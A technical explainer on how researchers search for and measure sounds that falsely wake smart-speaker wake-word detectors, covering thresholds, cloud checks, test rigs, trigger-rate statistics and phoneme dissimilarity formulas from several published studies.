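# Black-box search for sounds that falsely trigger wake-word detectors

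## How a wake-word detector decides, and what counts as a false trigger

Voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, are programs that take spoken commands. On a smart speaker, the assistant stays idle until someone says its wake word, a fixed word or phrase such as "Alexa", "Hey Siri" or "OK Google". A small model on the device, the wake-word detector, runs all the time and accepts or rejects each stretch of sound as the wake word. It is a kind of keyword spotter, a program that detects one or a few words in speech without transcribing the rest.

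A false trigger is a sound that the detector accepts even though it does not contain the wake word. In 2015, for example, Vaidya and colleagues showed that Google's assistant on a smartphone mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google". *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020), a study of eleven smart speakers, recounts this case. People mostly come across false triggers by accident, in conversation or with the television on, but a tester can also search for them by playing sounds to a device and noting which ones wake it. The search is "black-box" when the tester knows nothing about the model inside.

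False triggers mainly harm privacy, because a device that wakes by mistake starts recording and sends the recording to its maker. *FakeWake* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in which half of users woke their assistant by mistake once a week and 28.5% did so daily. It also cites a report of an Amazon Echo that sent a family's private conversation to people in the owner's contacts. False triggers are also a security risk, because a clip that sounds innocent to the owner could wake the device unnoticed and leave it open to commands.

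### From the microphone to the score

Makers put the detector on the device because sending every sound in a home to a server would be too invasive, and because a speaker lacks the computing power to run full speech recognition. The detector therefore has to be small. On a first-generation Echo, Schönherr and colleagues found that the model for the wake word "Computer" took less than 2 MB and that wake-word detection used about half of the processor's time.

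The detector receives sound as a stream of numbers called samples. Amazon's *Requirements for Cloud-Based Wake Word Verification* prescribes 16,000 samples a second for makers of Alexa products. The device writes the samples into a ring buffer, a fixed-size block of memory in which the newest samples overwrite the oldest. The buffer always holds the most recent sound, so the device can later retrieve what came just before the wake word.

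Software then cuts the recent sound into short overlapping frames, typically a few hundredths of a second long, and reduces each frame to a short list of acoustic features. These are usually mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe how the frame's energy is spread across frequency bands spaced roughly as the human ear separates them. A small neural network takes the features and outputs a score. Many devices first check for a voice, a step that Chen and colleagues describe as standard, with snippets of about three seconds. The design has changed little. *Your Home Remembers* (2026) describes a household assistant on an Android tablet that uses the same chain: 16-bit samples, a circular buffer, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, and a light recurrent network (one that processes frames in order and carries information from each to the next) to detect "OK Aura".

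In the last step on the device, the detector compares the score with a set threshold and accepts if the score reaches it. It repeats this continuously because the wake word can come at any time. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran a streaming test on a research detector, moving a 1.5-second window forward 0.1 seconds at a time and scoring each position. One spoken wake word can push several neighbouring windows over the threshold, so they merged these into a single event and allowed a new one only after the score had dropped and at least a second had passed.

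The same recording gets slightly different scores when played twice, because the detector's moving window lines up with it differently each time. Schönherr and colleagues give this as one reason their smart speakers did not always respond when a passage was replayed.

### Two errors and one threshold

A false acceptance is a sound without the wake word that scores at or above the detector's threshold, and a false rejection is a genuine wake word that scores below it. The false acceptance rate is the share of sounds without the wake word that the detector accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine wake words that it misses. A continuous stream doesn't divide naturally into separate sounds that can be counted, so engineers count false acceptances per hour instead.

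Changing the threshold trades missed wake words for false triggers, or the reverse. Every sound that passes a high threshold also passes a lower one, so lowering the threshold can only add acceptances, both of genuine wake words and of other sounds, and raising it can only remove them. In practice, some false triggers score higher than some genuine wake words, so no threshold eliminates both errors. Reducing both at once requires a model that better separates the scores of wake words from those of other sounds.

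Developers therefore set a tolerable rate for one error and accept the resulting rate of the other. Kim and colleagues allowed at most 0.5 false alarms an hour on a set of validation recordings and picked the threshold that missed the fewest wake words within that limit. On the test recordings, their full-size model gave 0.47 false alarms an hour and missed 4.51% of the wake words. With a step of 0.1 seconds, there are 36,000 windows an hour, so the limit allows about one false alarm for every 72,000 windows.

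*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) reports figures that show the trade-off between blocking genuine requests and letting through unintentional activations. It describes a later check, built for a commercial assistant at Samsung, that estimates after transcription how likely it is that the user did not mean to activate the assistant. Unlike a wake-word detector, which activates when its score reaches the threshold, this check suppresses the request when its estimate reaches the threshold. With the threshold at 0.85, the baseline system suppressed 6% of 100 clearly spoken genuine requests and let through 44.69% of 1,309 unintentional activations. At 0.95, it suppressed no genuine requests but let through 97.17% of the unintentional activations.

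### The inside of an Echo in 2019

Manufacturers seldom publish their thresholds. The most detailed public account of a commercial detector comes from Schönherr and colleagues, who gained full control of a first-generation Amazon Echo running firmware from October 2019 and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. Their figures are out of date and cover only one model of speaker, but they show how the parts of a detector fit together.

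The Echo's detector gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. The device accepted scores above 0.57 and logged those between 0.1 and 0.57 as "near misses", without turning on a light or uploading anything. While the device was playing music or in a call, the threshold for acceptance fell to 0.43, presumably because its own sound makes a person harder to hear. A sound that scored 0.50 was therefore a near miss when the device was silent but a false trigger when it was playing music, so results from a silent device do not carry over to one that is playing.

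When the Echo accepted a sound as its wake word, its light came on and it began streaming audio to Amazon, along with the wake word's position in the stream. Amazon's servers then checked the same audio with a second, larger model. Amazon introduced this step, called cloud verification, in May 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues also found it at Apple, Google and Microsoft. If the larger model did not detect the wake word, the server sent the Echo a stop command, and the light went out one to two seconds after it had come on.

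When a device triggered falsely, some private sound left the house before the cloud model checked for the wake word. The upload contained about half a second from before the supposed wake word and roughly another second for the word itself. If the cloud model made the same mistake as the device, ten seconds or more could follow. For many of the wake words, the cloud model also accepted about half of the false triggers in the study, but for Microsoft's Cortana it accepted only 8 of 197.

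The Echo sent microphone sound only while its light was on. Traffic from the other speakers fitted the same pattern except for Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload sounds that almost triggered it while its light was off, so that the server could reverse the device's decision. On a speaker that works this way, the light being off does not prove that no sound was uploaded.

### Fingerprints of advertisements

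A second model that checks for the wake word cannot help when an advertisement says "Alexa", because the word is actually present. The Echo and Amazon's cloud check therefore also use acoustic fingerprints, which identify a particular recording of the word. Amazon Science's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name*, published before the 2019 Super Bowl, explains the method. Software measures the sound's energy in a grid of frequency bands and time windows. It moves through the grid in two-by-two blocks, adds and subtracts the four values in a fixed way, and keeps only the sign of each result, as one bit. The fingerprints of two different utterances of "Alexa" differ in about half of their bits, as random strings would, so a clearly lower share means that both come from the same recording.

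The Echo checked each detected wake word against a small store of fingerprints of current commercials, and Amazon's servers checked it against a much larger one. Schönherr and colleagues counted 50 entries in the local store, about 40 of which changed every week. For broadcasts Amazon could not foresee, the servers also compared each request with some of the others arriving at about the same time, and treated a match with requests from at least two other customers as a media event. Fortune (2018) reported Amazon's claim that this could keep 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding.

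Fingerprints can mislead a tester, who may think the detector kept the device silent when the fingerprint store did. The store's matching was also inexact, since the opened Echo reported matches for commercials that had no entry in the store.

### Detectors and cloud checks since then

Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, last updated in November 2023, still describes a two-stage design in which the device detects the wake word and the cloud then confirms it. The device must send exactly 500 milliseconds of sound from before the wake word, which helps the server gauge the background noise. Amazon discards the recording if the cloud does not find the wake word.

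Amazon's newer accuracy figures are harder to use because they don't show how often a current Echo wakes by mistake. Amazon claimed that a new chip in the Echo devices it announced in September 2025 improved Alexa's ability to detect the wake word "by over 50%", and in June 2026 Amazon in India put the gain at "nearly 50%". Either figure could mean fewer missed wake words, fewer false triggers or both.

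Other developers have added further checks. The Samsung system runs after transcription, so it doesn't keep sound on the device before that point. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) instead describes a gate that runs on the device, decides whether speech is addressed to the device, and forwards only the sound it accepts. At a threshold of 0.70, the developers' own evaluation found 97% precision (the share of accepted speech that was meant for the device) and 93% recall (the share of speech meant for the device that was accepted). The same trade-off applies here, since a higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall. In September 2026, Saraswat and colleagues still called false wake-ups a persistent challenge.

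### What counts as a false trigger

A false trigger is a sound that does not contain the wake word but is accepted by the detector on the device. This excludes near misses but includes sounds that the cloud later rejects, because the device has already woken and sent audio to the cloud. Schönherr and colleagues label a trigger "local" if only the device accepts it and "local + cloud" if both do, a distinction worth recording in any test.

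Most disputes concern the first part. Schönherr and colleagues did not count "Alexander" as a false trigger for "Alexa". They discarded every case in which someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "computerized", "echoing" or "Amazonian". Amazon, however, lists "Alex" and "Alexis" among the words that may cause a false wake. Either rule is defensible, but counts made under different rules cannot be compared, so a tester should choose one before the search begins.

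A wake word spoken on television is a clearer case, because the detector has correctly detected the word even though nobody in the room was talking to it. In the newscasts that Schönherr and colleagues played, people said "Amazon" 62 times in reports on the company or the rainforest, and a careless count would have recorded these as detector errors. Saraswat and colleagues classify activations by whether the user intended them, so their unintentional activations may not all be false triggers.

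In Mandarin Chinese, unlike English, a syllable's tone (its pitch contour) can change the meaning, so a wake-word detector can falsely trigger on a word that differs from the wake word only in tone. Baidu's speaker wakes to "xiǎo dù xiǎo dù". The word "xiāo dú" (to disinfect) has the same consonants and vowels but different tones, and Chen and colleagues use a sentence with this word said twice as an example of a false trigger. It counts as false because a Mandarin speaker hears a different word. They call such words, real or invented, "fuzzy words".

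Sounds other than speech can cause false triggers, though they are not fuzzy words. Schönherr and colleagues observed only two such sounds that woke a speaker. A car horn in *The Simpsons* woke the speaker set to "Alexa", and a ringing telephone in another series woke the one set to "Amazon".

### What the tester can see

The ways to search for false triggers depend on how much of the detector the tester can see. With white-box access, the tester has the model's structure and parameters and can calculate how each small change in a sound would change the score. With score access, the tester can't see the model but gets a score for every sound. With decision-only access, the tester learns only whether the device woke.

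Anyone who buys a speaker has decision-only access, and Chen and colleagues assume nothing more. Their tester owns the device, can play as many sounds as time allows, and can see whether it wakes, for example from its indicator light, but does not know the detector's scores or training recordings. A tester could try to train a copy of the detector from its decisions, but Chen and colleagues note that most recent methods of this kind reach only about 70% agreement with the commercial systems they imitate.

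Losing access to the score is a serious handicap because a single play no longer shows how close a candidate (a sound the search tests) came to waking the device. On the 2019 Echo, a candidate that scored 0.05 and one that scored 0.56 both failed to wake the device, although the second was just below the threshold. A search with access to the scores would keep the second candidate and refine it. Repeated plays recover some of this information. The score shifts slightly from one play to the next, so a candidate close to the threshold wakes the device on some plays and not on others, and the search can try to increase the share of plays that succeed.

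## Measuring how often a sound wakes the device

A candidate word's trigger rate is the share of repeated plays that wake the device. A search may need tens of thousands of plays, so testers build an automated rig. A program turns the candidate into speech, plays it through a loudspeaker and checks whether the device wakes within a few seconds. It then returns the device to its idle state and repeats the test. After ten plays, it divides the number of wakes by ten. The search program can therefore treat the device as a function that takes a word and returns its trigger rate.

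### The voice and the lamp

A synthetic voice is convenient because it can pronounce any word and repeat it exactly. Chen and colleagues used the text-to-speech program pyttsx3, which can pronounce words that are not in any dictionary. They used its default male voice at about the speed of human speech. However, the tester cannot always control the pronunciation. Schönherr and colleagues could not choose between the two pronunciations of a word like "tomato" in Google's text-to-speech service, so they had five male and five female voices speak every word.

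Trigger rates measured with a synthetic voice may not hold for people. *LeakyPick* (Mitev, Pazii and colleagues, 2020) found that some words that woke an Amazon Echo Dot in Google's synthetic voice had no effect when a person said them. For *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant* (2021), Siegert asked volunteers to record 89 words and phrases that had woken Amazon's speakers in a synthetic voice. Only 150 of the 5,251 usable recordings, under 3%, woke an Echo Dot. Most of the 76 volunteers were not native English speakers, and more than half used a laptop microphone, which may explain part of the gap.

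Most test setups detect a wake by monitoring the device's indicator lamp. Schönherr and colleagues fixed a photoresistor, a component whose electrical resistance changes with light, over each speaker's lamp and covered it with reusable adhesive tape to keep out other light. Chen and colleagues connected a light sensor to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which passed each result to the laptop running the search. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, filmed seven smart speakers while playing them 134 hours of television, then compared each video frame with a picture of the idle speakers. The position of the change showed which speaker had woken. Lamps also light up for other reasons, so they checked every detection by eye and removed cases such as a lamp blinking red to signal a fault.

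### Resets and control plays

After a wake, the device listens for a command and may answer it. If the next candidate plays during this time, the device may treat it as a command, and the program will record a result unrelated to the candidate. The program should therefore wait at least until the lamp has gone out.

Schönherr and colleagues' program checked the speakers at regular intervals by playing each one's wake word and, after a short pause, the word "stop", which also ended any music or joke that an earlier false trigger had started. Checking all 11 speakers took about two and a half minutes. If a speaker failed to respond, or responded several times or for too long, the program restarted all the speakers through a remote-controlled power socket and checked them again. Dubois and colleagues switched their speakers off for five seconds before every episode and then gave them 90 seconds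 to start up.

Playing the genuine wake word as a control shows whether the device is still running and can pick up sound from the loudspeaker. Without these control plays, if the device crashes early in the night, every later candidate gets a trigger rate of zero, as if the detector had rejected it. Chen and colleagues do not mention control plays in their description of the setup.

A working device can also miss a control play by chance. In the last round of tests by Mitev and colleagues, "Alexa" woke the Echo Dot on nine plays out of ten. At that rate, one missed control is weak evidence of a fault, but a working device would miss two in a row only about once in a hundred pairs.

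Waiting and resetting limit how fast a search can run. Chen and colleagues report finding 965 fuzzy words within four hours. At ten plays each, these words alone required 9,650 plays. A single rig would have had 1.5 seconds per play, barely enough to play the word and check the lamp, so the four hours probably apply to each of their eight speakers separately, or to several rigs running at once.

### Watching the network instead

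Some devices have no light that shows when they are listening. For these, a tester can monitor the network for audio leaving the house. Mitev and colleagues built a box that does this from a Raspberry Pi and a small loudspeaker, for less than $40. It plays words aloud and also acts as the Wi-Fi access point for the devices under test, so it can record the size of every packet they send. The devices encrypt their traffic, but encryption does not hide the packets' size or timing.

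The box records one minute of traffic in silence and then one minute during which it plays a word every ten seconds. It groups the packets from each minute by size, counts the packets in each group, and compares the two sets of counts with a t-test, which checks whether two samples differ in their averages. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the sound had no effect. When the p-value falls below a threshold, the box reports that the device reacted.

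Mitev and colleagues set the p-value threshold at 0.42 to 0.43, rather than the usual 0.05, because this value worked best on recordings they had labelled. If the assumptions of the t-test held, about 42% of comparisons between two idle periods would fall below this threshold, but the measured share of false alarms was only 6%. The test's usual guarantee therefore does not apply, and the p-value is best read as a score with a tuned cut-off.

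At this threshold, the method detected 94% of the periods in which a device was sending sound and gave false alarms in 6% of the others. Mitev and colleagues describe this as 94% accuracy for eight devices, although the recordings for this test came from four. In three homes where people used their speakers normally, the method detected 93% of such periods and gave false alarms in 7% of the others.

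Such error rates are too high for finding words that wake a device, though they are acceptable for finding out which devices in a home send sound. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates wake the device. Testing each candidate once would flag about 19 of the 20 and about 59 of the other 980, so three quarters of the flagged candidates would be wrong. Mitev and colleagues advise repeating any positive test several times, since a burst of background traffic can cause a positive result. Each test also takes two minutes and gives only one yes-or-no result for six plays, so it doesn't measure the trigger rate. When Mitev and colleagues searched for words that wake the Echo Dot, they relied on the lamp, allowing it two seconds to light up after each play.

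Dubois and colleagues used a simpler traffic test, with a separate threshold for each type of speaker. They recorded a week of idle traffic and then at least 135 genuine requests per speaker. For the Echo Dot, idle traffic peaked at 8.9 kilobytes a second and every request reached at least 15.5, so they could separate the two with a threshold halfway between those values. For Apple's HomePod, idle traffic peaked at 146 kilobytes a second and some requests reached only 6.9, so no threshold could separate them. The wakes detected from HomePod traffic hardly overlapped with those seen on camera.

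On the other speakers, the traffic and camera results matched for 81% to 100% of the false triggers. The camera results matched the activation logs that Amazon and Google show their users even better, at 96.4% to 99.3%. Four false triggers that the camera detected were missing from the logs, and the traffic for three of these contained signs of an upload. Traffic is therefore useful for checking the lamp and the log, even where it is too unreliable for counting false triggers.

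### Three rigs side by side

| | Schönherr and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Mitev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 11 smart speakers | 8 smart speakers | 8 devices with microphones |
| Room | Sound-proof chamber | Quiet laboratory | Empty office; three homes |
| Distance | About 1 metre | 20 centimetres | Within earshot |
| Sounds | Recorded media; synthetic voices | One synthetic voice | One synthetic voice |
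| Sign of a wake | Lamp, with video and network recordings as a check | Lamp | Network traffic; lamp in the word search |
| Plays | Two in the search, then ten replays | Ten per word | About six per traffic test; ten per word in the word search |

A trigger rate depends on the test setup as well as on the sound and the device. At the same loudspeaker volume, and ignoring echoes, a sound is about 14 decibels quieter at 1 metre than at 20 centimetres. A word that wakes a smart speaker eight times out of ten in one setup may therefore have a quite different rate in another, even if both testers worked carefully. Reports of trigger rates should state the distance, volume, voice, room and device software version.

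### Using the lamp to infer the cloud's decision

The lamp also roughly indicates whether the maker's servers confirmed the wake word. The servers' stop command usually turns the lamp off within two seconds, so Schönherr and colleagues classified a wake as "local + cloud" if the speaker stayed active longer. A spoken answer, or a lamp pattern that appears only when the speaker is handling a request, also counted as confirmation. They classified all other wakes as "local".

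Two people classified the wakes independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was at least 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). The rule is therefore easy to apply consistently, but it could still misclassify wakes. For example, a slow internet connection could delay the stop command and make a local wake look confirmed.

A tester can check doubtful cases by adding a question, such as "will it rain today?", after the candidate sound. The device answers only if the cloud has also accepted the wake word. Amazon's voice history also marks rejected recordings as audio that was not intended for Alexa. Chen et al. and Mitev et al. counted every wake, whether or not the cloud confirmed it, so their figures are not comparable with counts of confirmed wakes alone.

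### Why the same sound works only sometimes

Results vary between plays of the same recording partly because the detector's window lines up differently with it each time. Schönherr and colleagues also point to background noise, which even their sound-proof chamber could only dampen, and to possible randomness in later stages of processing. Dubois and colleagues add that converting the microphone's signal into numbers may lose slightly different information each time. The maker may also change the detector between tests.

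Whether a sound wakes a device can vary a lot from run to run. Dubois and colleagues played all their television episodes twice, then did ten more runs of the scenes that had woken a speaker. Most of the false triggers occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Only a minority occurred in more than three quarters (20.7% on the Google Home Mini).

Schönherr and colleagues found more consistent results, with about 75% of their false triggers for Amazon and Google speakers waking the device on at least four of ten replays. Part of the difference comes from how the studies counted false triggers. In the Schönherr study, the lowest category starts at one wake in ten replays, so it left out sounds that never woke the device again, whereas Dubois and colleagues kept every sound that had woken it once. The quieter chamber may also have made the results more consistent.

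### What ten plays can show

Chance also limits what a tester can learn from a small number of plays. Suppose a candidate sound has a true trigger rate *p*, meaning that each play wakes the device with probability *p*, independently of the other plays. The probability of no wakes in ten plays is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. After ten plays without a wake, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true trigger rate is below about 26%. Lowering this upper bound to 5% takes 59 plays without a wake, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

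Results above zero are just as imprecise. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from under 1% to 45% for one wake in ten plays, from 19% to 81% for five, and from 56% to almost 100% for nine. In the word search by Mitev and colleagues, 23 words woke the Echo Dot on all ten plays and "Alexa" woke it on nine, but ten plays are too few to show that any of those words works better than the wake word.

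Sorting false triggers into categories doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from using few replays. Schönherr and colleagues called a false trigger highly reproducible if it woke the device on at least eight of ten replays. A sound with a true wake rate of 70% would meet that threshold in 38% of ten-replay tests and be placed in a lower category in the rest.

These calculations assume that the plays are independent and that the true rate stays the same. Ten plays in quick succession share the same background noise and device state, so they may provide less information than ten plays spread over a day. Playing the candidates in random order, with control plays in between, reduces this problem and makes a change in the device easier to notice.

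### Why the best candidates need fresh plays

A search tests many candidates and keeps those with the most wakes, which favours lucky candidates. Suppose it plays 1,000 candidates ten times each, and every candidate has a true trigger rate of 5%. Each has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of waking the device at least once, so about 400 will do so. About 12 will wake it at least three times and have measured trigger rates of 30% or more, although their true rate is still 5%. In ten fresh plays, about seven of the 12 would not wake the device at all.

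The same bias affects effective candidates. If 100 candidates with a true trigger rate of 50% are played ten times each, the best is almost certain to score at least eight out of ten, and there is a two-in-three chance that it will score nine or ten. If the tester publishes that score as the candidate's trigger rate, it will be much too high. A search with several rounds selects candidates in each one, so lucky scores can build up unless the program plays the surviving candidates again.

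Chen and colleagues counted a word as fuzzy if it woke the device at least once in ten plays. Of their 965 fuzzy words, 210 did so on only one to three plays, and some of these may have very low true rates. Another 521 woke their device on at least eight plays, which a word with a true rate of 5% would almost never do. Most of these 521 must be real false triggers, although their published rates may still be too high if they were calculated from the same plays used to select the words.

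Choosing sounds because they woke a device can also make the device appear to change. Dubois and colleagues noticed that many sounds that woke their Echo Dots in both original runs did so in fewer than a quarter of later runs, and suggested that Amazon's detector was adapting to the audio it received. Some decline would be expected without adaptation, because a sound that wakes the device only 30% of the time has a 9% chance of waking it twice in a row. The smaller decline for other brands' devices is better evidence of adaptation, because their sounds were selected the same way.

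The remedy is to choose the finalists with one set of plays and measure their trigger rates with another. Schönherr and colleagues did this by replaying each sound ten times after the two plays that had found it, but they left out sounds that never triggered the device in the replays, which raised the average. The number of verified triggers also differs between versions of the study. The 2020 version reports a data set of more than 1,000, while the abstract of the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022), gives more than 350.

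Fresh plays take little time when there are few finalists. At ten seconds per play, playing each of 20 finalists 60 times takes three hours and 20 minutes. A finalist that wakes the device on 30 of its 60 plays has a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%, which is roughly 25 percentage points wide. With five wakes in ten plays, the interval would be more than 60 points wide.

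## Measuring how far a sound is from the wake word

A search that rewards only a high trigger rate ends at the wake word or a respelling of it. For example, "Alecksa" woke an Echo Dot all ten times it was played, but it sounds almost the same as "Alexa". Chen and colleagues therefore also scored each candidate's dissimilarity, which measures how far its pronunciation is from that of the wake word.

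Such a number can also be used to find words that are close to the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues looked for dictionary words with a low dissimilarity to guess which ones would wake a smart speaker. The published formulas differ partly because the number should reflect what the detector confuses when it is used for guessing, but what people hear when it is used to find triggers that people would not mistake for the wake word.

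### Counting edits between phonemes

The simplest measure is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-symbol deletions, insertions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Letters make poor symbols for this purpose. "Alexa" is three edits from "alecksa", though the two sound alike, and "though" is only one edit from "tough", which sounds different.

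Both teams therefore compared phonemes. Schönherr and colleagues took their phonemes from a version of the Carnegie Mellon University pronouncing dictionary. It lists North American pronunciations for more than 130,000 words and writes each phoneme as one or two capital letters. "Alexa" is AH L EH K S AH, where AH is the weak vowel at both ends. "A lesson", one of the false triggers they found for "Alexa" in recorded media, is AH L EH S AH N, ignoring the gap between the words.

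| "Alexa" | AH | L | EH | K | S | AH | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a lesson" | AH | L | EH | – | S | AH | N |
| Edit | | | | deletion | | | insertion |

Deleting the K and inserting an N turns one into the other. Two edits divided by the six phonemes of the wake word give a dissimilarity of 0.33. Comparing the words position by position would have taken three substitutions, so the program has to find the best alignment first. It uses dynamic programming to find the fewest edits that turn each opening stretch of one word into each opening stretch of the other, using the results for shorter stretches to calculate those for longer ones.

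Plain edit distance weights every edit equally. Replacing K with the similar sound G counts as much as replacing it with a vowel, and a missing sound counts as much as an extra one. The two published refinements address this in different ways.

### Weights fitted to the speakers' mistakes

Schönherr and colleagues gave each kind of edit its own weight:

*L* = (*sS* + *dD* + *iI*) / *N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions; *s*, *d* and *i* are their weights; and *N* is the number of phonemes in the wake word. A deletion here means the candidate lacks a phoneme of the wake word.

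To find the weights, they played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices to their speakers and recorded 826 triggers. They then tried weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05, sorted the words from least to most dissimilar under each set of weights, and looked for the set that placed the lowest-ranked trigger as high in the list as possible. The result was *s* = 1.46, *d* = 1.30 and *i* = 0.24. The first two values are outside the search range, probably because the weights were rescaled afterward. Weights of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.15 give these numbers when multiplied so that they average 1. Rescaling doesn't affect the sorting, which depends only on the weights' proportions.

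A missing phoneme therefore adds more than five times as much to the dissimilarity as an extra one. This fits Schönherr and colleagues' expectation that a word lacking an important sound of the wake word was unlikely to be mistaken for it. With these weights, "a lesson" has a dissimilarity of (1.30 + 0.24) / 6, or about 0.26.

The team fitted the weights to only 255 of the 826 triggers, after removing every trigger that no set of weights could place among the 500 nearest words. The weights describe false triggers that resemble the wake word phoneme by phoneme, but are little help in explaining the other 571.

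### Costs for individual phonemes

The value of 0.26 is the same for all phonemes. In the full version of the measure, Schönherr and colleagues multiplied each weight by a factor specific to the phoneme, which they obtained by forced alignment. Developers normally use this technique when training speech recognisers. Given a recording and its transcription, the recogniser identifies which stretch of sound belongs to which phoneme and returns a score for how well the two match. Altering the transcription worsens the score, and the size of the drop shows how much the alteration matters.

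To measure the cost of deleting the phoneme AH, the team used test words such as "little" (L IH T AH L). The recogniser scored a synthetic recording of the word against the correct transcription and then against L IH T L. The difference between the two scores was the cost of deleting AH from that word. The team did this for 100 random words containing AH, each in ten voices, and averaged the results. They measured substitution costs by replacing the phoneme with every other one in turn, and insertion costs by adding it to the transcription. They then scaled the costs so that the average was 1.

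For "a lesson", the full formula is (1.30 × the cost of deleting K + 0.24 × the cost of inserting N) / 6. It gives 0.26 only if both costs are average.

These costs come from a general speech recogniser, not from the detectors in the speakers, so they reflect how easily that recogniser confuses one phoneme with another. The team also scaled the costs separately for each phoneme, so that its average substitution cost is 1. As a result, the costs show which replacement for K has the lowest cost, but not whether K is harder to replace than L. The dictionary searches test how well the measure predicts real triggers.

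### Costs from the way people form sounds

For English, Chen and colleagues did not fit any weights to the speakers. Their formula is

dissimilarity = (*D* + *I* + 2 × the summed substitution costs) / (*m* + *n*)

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of phonemes in the two words. Each substitution costs between 0 and 1, depending on how different the two phonemes are. Because of the factor of 2, a substitution with the full cost of 1 counts as much as a deletion and an insertion together. The result always lies between 0 and 1, whereas Schönherr's formula gives 1.46 when every phoneme of the wake word has an average-cost replacement.

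The substitution costs are based on *PanPhon* (Mortensen, Littell and colleagues, 2016), which describes speech sounds by 21 articulatory features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate or air flows through the nose. According to PanPhon's *Tools for using the International Phonetic Alphabet with phonological features*, the software can either count the features in which two sounds differ or weight each feature separately. Chen and colleagues do not specify which they chose. With simple counting, K and G, which differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate, would have a substitution cost of 1/21, or about 0.05.

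"A lesson" needs no substitution, so its dissimilarity is 2/12, or 0.17, again ignoring the space between the words. Chen and colleagues seem to have counted a space as a symbol. Their published values of 0.14 for "alexa a" and 0.20 for "alexa c" match 2/14 and 3/15, which the formula gives only if the space is one of the insertions. Counting the space would give "a lesson" a dissimilarity of 3/13, or 0.23.

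### A separate formula for Mandarin

A Mandarin syllable consists of an optional initial consonant, a final (the vowel and any sound after it) and a tone. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between two syllables with DIMSIM, an algorithm based on a learned phonetic embedding. An embedding assigns each item a position in space, here so that similar initials lie close together, and likewise similar finals. The dissimilarity of two words of *n* syllables is then

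(1/*n*) × the sum of tanh(*distance*/100) over all syllables

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones towards 1. A syllable distance of 10 becomes 0.10, one of 100 becomes 0.76, and one of 300 becomes 0.995. The wake words in the study all have four syllables, so each syllable can add at most 0.25 after averaging. The most dissimilar fuzzy word for Baidu's "xiǎo dù xiǎo dù" is "xiǎo lǒng xiǎo lǒng", with a published value of 0.30. The two unchanged syllables add nothing, so each "lǒng" must contribute about 0.60 before averaging, which corresponds to a distance of about 69.

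The formula compares the first syllable of the sound with the first syllable of the wake word, the second with the second, and so on. Unlike edit distance, it does not allow insertions or deletions, so it cannot match a wake word that starts one syllable late.

### One candidate, several values

The formulas give different values for the same change and rank changes differently. The table applies them to four changes to "Alexa", with all of Schönherr's phoneme weights set to 1 and the simple feature count used for K and G.

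| Change to "Alexa" | Plain edit distance | Schönherr and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| N added at the end | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| First AH missing | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| G instead of K | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| "a lesson" | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

With Schönherr's weights, replacing K with G adds six times as much distance as inserting an N, but with the FakeWake formula it adds almost none. The gap would probably narrow with the real phoneme weights, but a dissimilarity of 0.25 would still mean different things in the two studies. A report therefore has to state the formula, the weights and the treatment of spaces along with the value.

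The same caution applies within FakeWake. Chen and colleagues list a mean dissimilarity of 15.28% for the Amazon Echo and 6.26% for Xiaomi's speaker, but the first figure comes from the English formula and the second from the Chinese one, so they do not show that the Echo's fuzzy words sound less like its wake word than Xiaomi's do. In the listening test, people judged that the Echo's sound more like it.

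### Where the measures fail

Tone has almost no effect on the dissimilarity that the Chinese formula gives. Of the 63 fuzzy words for Baidu's speaker, 14 differ from "xiǎo dù xiǎo dù" only in their tones, and all 14 have a dissimilarity that rounds to 0.00. One of them, "xiāo dú" (to disinfect) said twice, woke the speaker on eight of ten plays. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), who also use DIMSIM, write in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* that people find it extremely easy to tell two tones apart. By their account, DIMSIM's released code adds only 0.1 for each step between two tone numbers. Mandarin has four numbered tones, so the largest change adds 0.3. Dividing that by 100 gives 0.003, which rounds to 0.00.

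Initial consonants seem to have the opposite problem. AliGenie, Alibaba's assistant, wakes to "tiān māo jīng líng". Replacing "tiān" with "yān", which is nearly the same syllable without the T, gives a dissimilarity of 0.25, the most that one syllable can add. Replacing it with "tān" gives 0.00. The fuzzy words for Xiaomi's "xiǎo ài tóng xué" jump similarly, from 0.02 for "qiāo āi dōng sè" to 0.27 for "qiāo cāi dōng sè". The formula apparently assigns the maximum whenever only one of the two syllables begins with a full consonant. All ten of AliGenie's highest values and all five of Xiaomi's come from such candidates, so they may rank highest more because of the formula than because of how different they sound.

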